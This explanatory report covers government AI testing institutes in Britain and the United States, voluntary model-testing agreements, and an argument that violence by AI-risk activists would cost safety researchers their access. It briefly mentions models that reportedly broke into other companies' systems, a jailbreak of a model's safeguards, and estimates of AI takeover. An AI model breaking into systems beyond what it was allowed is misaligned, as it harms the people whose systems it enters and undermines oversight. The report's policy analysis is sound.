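# Government AI safety institutes, voluntary model testing and the need for safety researchers to be seen as moderate

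## The institutes, the researchers and the claim about moderation

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. In Britain and the United States, developers give the testers access voluntarily, and no law requires them to. Many of the testers come from a community of researchers who think that AI could cause a catastrophe. People in that community have a practical argument against using violence for their cause, which is that it would make them look like extremists, and companies and officials would stop giving them access.

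The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit. It was the first publicly backed body of its kind in any country, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name suited a focus on risks "with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* describes as a marked departure from its first mandate.

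Under its new name, the institute's remit still covered more than threats from criminals and hostile states. In a statement to Parliament ten days after Munich, the government said that some risks may come from the models themselves, citing the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It called the institute critical to dealing with these risks, which safety researchers have spent their careers working on.

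The American body (the US centre) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, created under President Joe Biden's executive order on AI to lead American work on AI safety and trust. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes its main role as more or less unchanged. Staff would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models, but with more emphasis on what the department called "demonstrable risks". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples.

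In late September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. By 12 October news reports were calling the centre by its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which now heads its official web page.

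The US centre receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its staff had nonetheless completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to the Commerce Department figure reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre also had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. An organisation this small cannot easily train its own experts from nothing, so it has to find people who already know how to do the work.

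### Who the researchers are

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some design tests for dangerous abilities. Others work on alignment, which means getting a system to follow human values and safety rules. Some also campaign for regulation. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) calls both researchers and advocates "safetyists". Its examples are Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who used to work at Google, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely discussed forecast of disaster.

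Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and time. An AFP explainer that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran in October 2026 traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that if people ought to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, they ought also to make larger sacrifices for strangers abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. Two financial professionals founded GiveWell in 2007 to measure what charities achieve. In 2009, two Oxford philosophers founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to give away at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. A good deal of EA money has gone to AI, partly through the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

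Much of the original alarm about AI came from a neighbouring movement, rationalism. It began as an online community whose central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argued as early as the 2000s that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. According to *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, rationalists identify the danger, and effective altruists fund the work on it and recruit people to do it.

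That goes most of the way to explaining why the institutes recruit here, although the explanation is an inference from where the expertise sits. For years few people outside these circles would pay anyone to ask whether a model might deceive its operators. When governments decided in 2023 that they needed such people, the candidates were mostly at AI companies or at organisations with EA funding, and a fair number had been at both. The man whom the US centre hired as its director in April 2026, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. (He lasted four days.)

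The factions are easier to define than to assign people to. Texas Public Radio's guide separates effective altruists, who mainly provide funding, from safetyists, who research and advocate, but it places Yudkowsky among the effective altruists. AFP places him among the rationalists. The guide also describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as "considered to be aligned" with effective altruism, whereas AFP begins by reporting that he denies being part of it. Journalists who set out to map the factions disagree about where the best-known people belong, so a busy official is unlikely to draw the lines more finely. This matters for the argument about violence, which depends on outsiders treating the whole community as one group.

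### The argument in five premises

In this report, a *channel* is any arrangement that gives safety researchers access to unreleased models, official information or decision-makers, such as a post at an institute, a testing agreement or an advisory seat. The argument runs as follows.

1. Companies and officials open channels at their own discretion, and can close them.
2. They favour people who seem moderate, meaning reasonable in their views, lawful in their methods and untied to extremists.
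3. Security vetting, the formal check of a person's record, associations and reliability before access to classified material or a sensitive post, gives officials a means of excluding those who do not.
4. When someone who shares the fear of AI commits an act of violence, safety researchers as a group come to seem extreme, including those who have never heard of the attacker.
5. Officials or companies then close the channel.

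The conclusion is that violence meant to stop dangerous AI would take away one of the few ways safety researchers have to learn what unreleased models can do and tell people in power about it.

No single writer appears to have set out all five steps. The full version is a reconstruction from points that different people have argued separately, none of whom included the step about vetting.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, comes closest to stating the argument in full. It was online by March 2026, a month before a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so it is a prediction rather than a reaction to that attack. The post gives eighteen short reasons why violence would backfire, and several together come close to premises 4 and 5. According to the post, one act would "permanently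 brand the entire movement as extremist". AI companies would cancel external audits and keep anyone sympathetic to safety away from their leaders, and politicians would avoid the movement: "Meetings would be canceled, hearings postponed, and briefings rejected."

The post refers to vetting only by implication. Another of its eighteen reasons is that violence would turn AI safety from a policy debate into a security threat, which would move decisions from open forums to classified settings. A researcher without a clearance would then be excluded, regardless of what anyone thought of the research. The post doesn't include this last step, but it is probably the best reason for including premise 3 in the argument. Without it, the premise seems unnecessary, because an official with full discretion can decline to appoint someone anyway.

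The post lists things that "would likely" happen but offers no cases, which limits its value as evidence. One commenter complained that people who favour violence will not turn up to correct the post, so its mistakes will survive. The writer conceded the point and added that two AI systems had checked the draft for errors. One of them had suggested making the strongest case for the other side, but the writer declined for fear of being quoted out of context. That decision is understandable, but it means that the argument has had less hostile scrutiny than its popularity might suggest. The same is likely to be true wherever people make the argument.

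Another commenter disputed premise 4, arguing that any violence would probably come from a splinter group that wanted to distinguish itself from the mainstream, and that radical environmentalists had done little damage to ordinary climate activism. A second LessWrong post, *You can't trust violence*, published just after the attack on Altman, draws the opposite lesson from the environmental movement. Its writer once looked up what "ecoterrorists" had done and found little beyond arson and tree-spiking. Yet those few acts brought the word into common use and made environmentalists in general seem more radical than they are. The writer wants activists to count property damage as violence, because arguing over definitions cannot undo the harm of being *perceived* as violent.

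Both writers could be right, because a movement can acquire an ugly label and still keep its meetings with ministers. Neither offers evidence about access, which is required to support premise 5. The environmental comparison is inconclusive until somebody checks what happened to the environmentalists who were already inside government.

Campaigners for a pause in AI development share the fear behind premise 4. Maxime Fournes of the campaign group PauseAI told reporters after the attack that further violence could cast an overwhelmingly peaceful movement in a negative light, according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. But in the same report, the sociologist Doug McAdam said that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible. Scholars call a change in moderates' credibility, in either direction, a radical flank effect. If the effect were positive here, premise 4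 would be wrong about its direction, and officials would readily turn to the respectable researchers.

At least some critics did treat the community as a single body. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* criticizes a "well-funded and pedigreed coalition" of people aligned with effective altruism, and treats the identity of the man with the bottle as less important than the ideas that moved him. This is an example of premise 4, but it comes from an opponent. It shows that anyone who wanted to make the association could, but not whether the people who grant access believed it.

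Yudkowsky's response to the attack, *Only law can prevent extinction* (2026), barely discusses the channels. His main argument is that violence could not achieve its aim. A ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere, he argues, because a system built in Iceland would kill people in California just as surely, and removing one executive or ruining one company only sends the chips and researchers to competitors. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of the victims. He thinks a treaty with predictable enforcement could work, but that requires politicians. He comes closest to premise 4 when he writes that factions that abandon their morals "lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, and then they fail".

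He appeals to statistics for this, and a commenter who had reviewed the research supplied some. A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues covered experiments in which researchers showed people news reports of violent or nonviolent protests and then measured how favourably they viewed the cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The estimated effect of violent protest was −0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so the true effect could well be zero. These results support nonviolence as the better tactic, but they are weak evidence that violence turns the public against a cause. The subjects were also members of the public, and a civil servant who has to approve an appointment may be much more nervous than they were.

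PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, condemned the attack without mentioning access to models or to officials. PauseAI's statement, which The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reproduces, called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for" and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told the press that violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI.

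They also didn't need to, because the moral case against violence does not rest on the five premises. Throwing a firebomb at a family's house would be just as wrong if all five were false. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific writer on AI who shares the fear of extinction, wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective." He had noticed critics treating every practical argument against violence as an admission that the person making it would use violence if it worked. He answered that people dwell on the practical arguments because those aren't obvious, whereas almost everyone already agrees about the morality.

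## How a voluntary testing agreement works and who can end it

The contracts behind testing agreements are secret, so we can't check premise 1 by looking for an exit clause in them. The remaining evidence is the official description of how testing works and what happened in 2026 when somebody wanted access to stop.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation starts when a developer offers a new model to the testers. The version that customers use has safeguards, such as training that makes it refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that catch some of what slips through. If a model refuses to plan a break-in to a power company's network, the tester does not learn whether it could have done so. Testers need to know this because users find ways around safeguards, known as jailbreaks, and anyone who stole a copy of the model could try to remove its safeguards. Developers therefore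 "frequently" supply the US centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 5 May 2026.

The testers then try to draw out any dangerous abilities the model has. Evaluators from other parts of the government may join the centre's own staff in this work. These evaluators regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which normally only people with a security clearance can enter. The notice doesn't explain why this is necessary, but a likely reason is that some of the test questions and their answers are secret. Testers need the right answers to judge a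 model's advice about a weapon, and the government would rather not keep those answers on an ordinary computer.

Testing gives the company suggestions for making the model safer. It also shows officials what the model can do and informs them, in the 2026 notice's wording, about "the state of international AI competition". The company then decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as it is. Neither the 2026 notice nor its 2024 predecessor mentions any power for the centre to hold a model back, and the 2026 notice describes product improvements as "voluntary". Testing can also continue after release. Some of the centre's 40-odd evaluations were of models that were still unreleased in May 2026.

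A safety researcher at the centre can therefore influence a release only by persuading people. The company may act on a finding, or an official who reads it may press the company to act. But the researcher learns what an unreleased model can do with its safeguards off, which very few people outside the company ever learn.

### What the agreements contain

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, which the institute announced on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what two parties intend to do and often isn't enforceable in court. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to "major new models" before and after release. They also provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give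 the companies feedback on safety.

The institute kept the memoranda private. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), and the texts do not appear to have been published since. A release schedule or a description of how a model's safeguards can be removed would be valuable to a competitor, but it is harder to see why a termination clause would be commercially sensitive.

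The 2024 notice tied the agreements to President Biden's executive order on AI and to voluntary commitments companies had made to his administration. The agreements continued after Biden left office less than five months later. By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated both agreements to reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. It announced the new versions alongside its first agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware noted that every major American developer of frontier models was now taking part.

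Nobody has published what changed in the renegotiation, but the two notices differ in emphasis. The 2024 notice is mostly about safety research and names the British institute as a partner. The 2026 notice is mostly about national security and competition with other countries, and leaves Britain out. These are press releases, not contracts, but the omission looks more significant given what happened that September.

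Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements the centre signed in May a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first to beat China. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering a compulsory review of new models, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. In June, Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported in Reuters' *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that details of the agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. NIST's notice survives, but it is short.

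It contains nothing about how long an agreement runs, how much notice a party must give before leaving, who chooses the testers, or whether a company can object to a particular tester. Its only comment on drafting is that the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. This leaves a gap in the case for premise 1. "Voluntary" means that no law made a company sign, but a company can volunteer for a binding contract, so it may not be free to leave whenever it likes. For all anyone outside knows, OpenAI could have promised the centre every major model for the next three years.

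It would be surprising for a company to promise that, and premise 1 is probably right about the law. But the agreements have held up better in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. The dispute gave Anthropic a very good excuse to stop showing its models to the government, but it renegotiated its testing agreement and stayed in.

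### What each side gains, and why it matters who the testers are

Anthropic's persistence makes more sense given what a developer gets from testing. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the centre's technical, scientific and national security expertise complemented the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. A software company can employ excellent chemists and hackers, but it will not know what the intelligence agencies know about who is trying to build what. Lutnick also made the centre the industry's main government contact for testing, which spares developers from dealing with many agencies separately. A record of successful voluntary testing is also a good argument against the compulsory review that the White House is considering, though companies have less reason to advertise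 this benefit.

Testing gives officials early warning about a model's abilities. If a model can find security holes that earlier ones couldn't, a few weeks' notice lets the government fix its own systems before anyone else has the model. Britain has another reason to test models, because it has few frontier developers and its institute gives it a foothold in the technology and a diplomatic role. According to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has pitched the country as an "honest broker" among the nations policing AI.

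Testing under these agreements requires the developer to give a few people access to a model it considers too dangerous to sell. A tester with an unguarded model could use it to attack a real network, ask it for help with a weapon and keep the answers, or tell a journalist or a rival company what it can do. Developers and agencies can log every request, lock the machines in a secure room and make everyone sign a nondisclosure agreement. But these precautions work less well here than in most jobs, because even an honest tester spends all day asking the model for harmful things. The record of a legitimate test may look much like the record of a malicious one, so the company has to rely to some degree on the tester's character.

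The closest thing to a public rule on this is the executive order behind the government's cyber tests. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, which is the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage. The order doesn't define these requirements and includes nothing about a tester's opinions.

Even so, a researcher's opinions might matter. Someone who thinks a company is endangering everyone alive has a motive for leaking that an indifferent contractor lacks. To the company, the most worried researchers may be both the most useful testers and the riskiest. Instead of canceling the agreement, it could ask the agency to assign someone else, and because the staffing terms are secret, outsiders would probably never find out. A channel can therefore close for one researcher while the agreement continues.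 This is an inference about incentives, since neither NIST notice mentions a developer objecting to a tester. But anyone making the argument about violence should worry most about this kind of closure, because the company loses almost nothing by it.

### The cyber tests of August 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, adding a second testing arrangement with different agencies in charge. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order would harm American competitiveness, and it cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

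The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the procedure. Agencies first develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. The general public may wait longer, since the 30 days come before this first limited release.

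Developers can decline all of this. The order's section on testing ends with a clause that bars using it to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial machinery it creates, including classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period.

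The agencies had 60 days to finish the framework. On 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, a White House official said the agencies had finished. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) stressed that the government was inviting the companies rather than compelling them. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August. There was no plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains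 hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, so outsiders cannot read the terms of either American testing arrangement.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objects to the concentration of power in the NSA director. The director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is able to catch a mistake. The government also has not published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The group proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and Defense Department contracts and do not depend on developers for funding. NIST would publish the criteria for partners, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

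The order matters to safety researchers because it puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the work. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, is among the bodies they consult. The US centre is part of NIST, so a researcher there could keep the job, the testing agreement and the security pass but still lose influence as the important decisions about hacking moved to the NSA. The critics' remedy wouldn't change this much, because it would replace one group of people with clearances with a slightly larger group.

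### Britain loses access and gets it back

UK AISI's access is voluntary, like the American centre's, with the added difficulty that the leading developers are in another country. For most of the institute's history this did not seem to matter. Then on 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a set of approved American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

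The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He emphasised that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and had "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers. Little else is publicly known about the British terms, but they evidently did not guarantee access. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not given the institute a reason for the lack of access.

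British officials at first blamed the industry, telling the Financial Times that the decision pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. British officials may therefore have been wrong for more than three weeks about who had shut them out. If a government institute in daily contact with Anthropic could not be sure why it had lost access, an individual researcher in the same position has little chance of finding out.

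A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The claim is hard to assess. UK AISI had tested Astra before release, which fits the claim only if American agencies had reviewed the model first. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or earlier American reviews were quick enough that the British did not notice them.

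Legally, this was only a request, but Anthropic had recently seen what the government could order instead. On Tuesday 9 June it had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received an export-control directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Biswas reports in *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for all customers.

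According to Axios' account in The Nation Thailand's *US orders Anthropic to halt foreign access to top AI models*, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to impose the controls, and the administration wanted to keep out foreign governments as well as private users. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and it thought the matter was a misunderstanding. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, also attributes the decision to a reported bypass of the safeguards.

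The directive came ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any intention to create a licensing system. It didn't contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only the order's own section on testing and doesn't affect export-control law. But the directive makes the September request look less voluntary, because a company that has had to switch off its two best models on a Friday evening is likely to treat the same government's next request with some care.

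On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report, though Trump's representatives and both companies had not yet responded to requests for comment. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the reversal in a speech the next day. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

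This episode supports premise 1 in that someone closed a channel at will, without a law and apparently without much warning. But the companies had less discretion than the premise implies, and the White House had more. The stated reason also had nothing to do with the testers' beliefs, and the White House would presumably have made the same request if nobody at UK AISI had ever heard of effective altruism. The institute got its access back because a minister lobbied for it, not because it seemed more moderate.

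None of this rules out a closure over extremism. But impeccable behavior protects safety researchers against only one of several ways to lose access, and nothing in the public record from the summer and autumn of 2026 suggests that extremism was the reason that mattered.

### Who can close a channel, and how quickly

Legislatures are the slowest of the bodies that could end an agreement. Congress could cut off the US centre's funding or abolish it, but either would normally take months and leave a public record. A minister or a company can act within a day and may not have to tell anyone. The US centre has no permanent basis in law, and bills to give it one had not passed by May 2026. This leaves Congress with little to repeal, but it also leaves the Commerce Secretary free to redirect the centre.

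The table includes acts that narrow a channel as well as acts that end one. Its entries on speed are based on what has happened so far, because any notice periods in the agreements remain secret.

| Who | Act | How fast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Withholds a model from testers | Immediately, unless a secret term prevents it | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, though the White House may have asked it to (ITPro) |
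| Company | Objects to a particular tester | Unknown | No public case |
| Commerce Secretary | Orders changes to the agreements or the centre's priorities | Months | The centre renegotiated its 2024 agreements by May 2026 (NIST) |
| Commerce Secretary | Imposes export controls on a model | Hours | Anthropic switched off two models for all customers in June 2026 (Biswas) |
| NSA director | Decides which models the cyber tests cover | Unknown | The agencies finished the framework in August 2026, but the threshold is classified |
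| White House | Asks companies to hold models back | As soon as they comply | Politico reported the request about UK AISI on 24 September 2026, and the Telegraph reported its reversal on 11 October |
| White House | Forces out the head of the centre | Days | Collin Burns lasted four days in April 2026 (Tom's Hardware) |
| British technology secretary | Changes UK AISI's remit | On announcement | The institute gave up work on bias in February 2025 |
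| Congress or Parliament | Cuts an institute's funding or changes its powers by law | Usually months or longer | Bills to put the US centre on a legal footing had not passed by May 2026 |

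## What counts as moderate: four tests applied to appointments

Premise 2 is that companies and officials favour people who seem moderate. But "moderate" can mean at least four things, and an official who turns someone down as too extreme could have any of them in mind.

A researcher can be moderate in their *claims*, describing the risk from AI in terms that most listeners find reasonable, and in their *methods*, keeping to the law and refusing to use violence. They can have acceptable *ties*, so that nobody who grants access distrusts their employers, funders or friends. They can also be *politically acceptable* to the government of the day, whatever that government wants. The original premise covers claims, methods and ties, but the only ties it mentions are to extremists. Officials also distrust many groups that nobody would call extreme, such as a company they are fighting in court.

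A person can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. Yudkowsky's forecast is extreme, but he rejects violence. Somebody who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand but burned down a data centre would be moderate in forecast and immoderate in conduct. An engineer with no opinion about catastrophe can suddenly become unacceptable because her employer has quarrelled with a minister.

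Researchers also control some of these more than others. They choose their own methods but have very little influence over who wins an election. Their control over ties is somewhere in between, because they can't undo a past job, and a stranger's crime can change how an old connection looks. Premise 4 relies on this last possibility, since an attack doesn't change researchers' methods but can make belonging to the community look like a tie to extremists. The most relevant appointments are therefore those that someone opposed because of the candidate's ties.

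### Paul Christiano at the US centre

Christiano is one of the best-known alignment researchers. He ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and started a project to test companies' most advanced models. That project is now part of METR, an independent evaluator.

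In March 2024, before the Commerce Department had announced any appointment, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff members and scientists were threatening to resign if Paul Christiano joined the new AI Safety Institute. They objected that officials had allegedly rushed him through hiring without telling anyone, on the direct orders of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary. They also objected that his association with effective altruism and with longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should take priority, could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity.

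The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge" of the situation, and did not say whether they worked at NIST. It named nobody who had threatened to leave and gave no number. A month later an Ars Technica report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the story controversial and treated the staff opposition as a rumour. It also gave a slightly different reason for the supposed revolt, which was "seemingly" about Christiano's "AI doomer" views. (Slashdot's headline promoted him, too. Elizabeth Kelly ran the institute, and Christiano was one of several senior people joining her.)

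So it isn't clear whether the objectors, however many there were, disliked Christiano's claims or his ties. The difference would have mattered to him because he could have answered objections to his claims by explaining how he reached his estimates, but nothing he said about AI would have changed who his friends were.

There was also a reasonable objection that had little to do with extremism. NIST's measurements are useful because nobody suspects its scientists of wanting a particular answer. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that NIST was in "uncharted territory" in trying to evaluate hypothetical risks, and that he understood why its scientists would be apprehensive. If an appointment drove out the agency's "superstar scientists", he hoped the secretary would reconsider it. But he also considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on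 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that President Biden's executive order had given the institute. Kaushik's concern about scientific independence would apply equally to a candidate who was certain that AI was harmless.

Christiano's claims were stark. On a podcast in 2023 he put the chance of doom at about 50/50, and SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated the remark in its report on his appointment. His written estimates from the same year separate the possible outcomes. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. He thought there was a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and an 11 per cent chance that most would die because of a takeover. His highest figure, 46 per cent, was for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up" its future within those ten years. The podcast figure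 is close to this last estimate, so anyone who took it as the chance that AI would kill us all was overstating his view several times over.

He warned readers not to take the figures too seriously, since he might say 33, 50 or 66 per cent on different days. He also guessed that the chance of takeover would be about 50 per cent without any policy effort to prevent it, more than double his estimate with a realistic effort. By his own estimates, a government job was a sensible use of his time.

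None of this is moderate by the usual standards of government, where a one-in-five chance that most people die would normally be unacceptable. But some people in Christiano's circles put the risk at 80 or 90 per cent, and to them he was an optimist. Whether he passed the test on claims therefore depends on which group is judging.

Raimondo appointed him anyway, in April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him as head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models, focusing on abilities relevant to national security. Raimondo called the new leaders "the best in their fields". By then his estimates were public and the staff complaints had been in the press for a month, so she presumably knew about both. She announced him alongside four other people, including a Stanford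 political scientist who would deal with civil society groups. This mix may have reassured anyone who feared that a single movement was taking over the institute.

If the staff objections were real, ties to effective altruism could cause trouble for a candidate in 2024, though a determined secretary could ignore it. Nobody is reported to have cited violence, or sympathy with it, as a reason to keep Christiano out.

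He then stayed on after the administration that hired him left office. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, still describes him as head of AI safety and cites him as an example of the centre's technical talent, which it says many people consider some of the strongest in Washington. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its praise for safety researchers is slightly weaker evidence. His title had probably changed by then. He calls himself a technical adviser at the centre in MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a biography on the website of a programme that trains safety researchers.

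The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has since put Christiano on its board and on the committee that oversees the company's safety and security. Its announcement describes him as a senior technical adviser to the US centre who will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations, the work Raimondo had hired him to do. He therefore gave up much of his original channel of influence, but he did so to avoid a conflict of interest after gaining another channel inside OpenAI.

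His claims had become starker in the meantime. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces him as the head of the Alignment Research Center and describes his time at the institute as past, but does not make clear whether he still advises it. In the interview, published in November 2026, Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. His 2023 estimate of 22 per cent had no such deadline. He also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and he wants them to pause further algorithmic progress until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. He was speaking as a private citizen, but he was also on the board of the foundation that controls one of those developers. The foundation had welcomed him as someone prepared to "challenge prevailing assumptions",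 which these statements seem to do.

### Collin Burns and the director's job

The two accounts of what happened to Collin Burns in April 2026 differ on why he left, and even on whether he ever had the job.

The Washington Post reported that White House officials worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic because of the company's dispute with the administration. According to Tom's Hardware, Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to become director, and he was out four days later. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, also citing the Post, adds that somebody demanded his resignation after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

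The Commerce Department described a more routine change of plan. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department had picked Burns but chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to a note at the foot of the article, an earlier version said that Burns would leave the centre. The correction favours the department's account, because someone who is still being onboarded arguably has no post to leave.

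The two accounts are compatible on the main point. The department said whom it chose and when, but the Post also gave a reason. The White House could have told the department to choose someone else, in which case the official's statement would be accurate but would omit that instruction and the reason for it.

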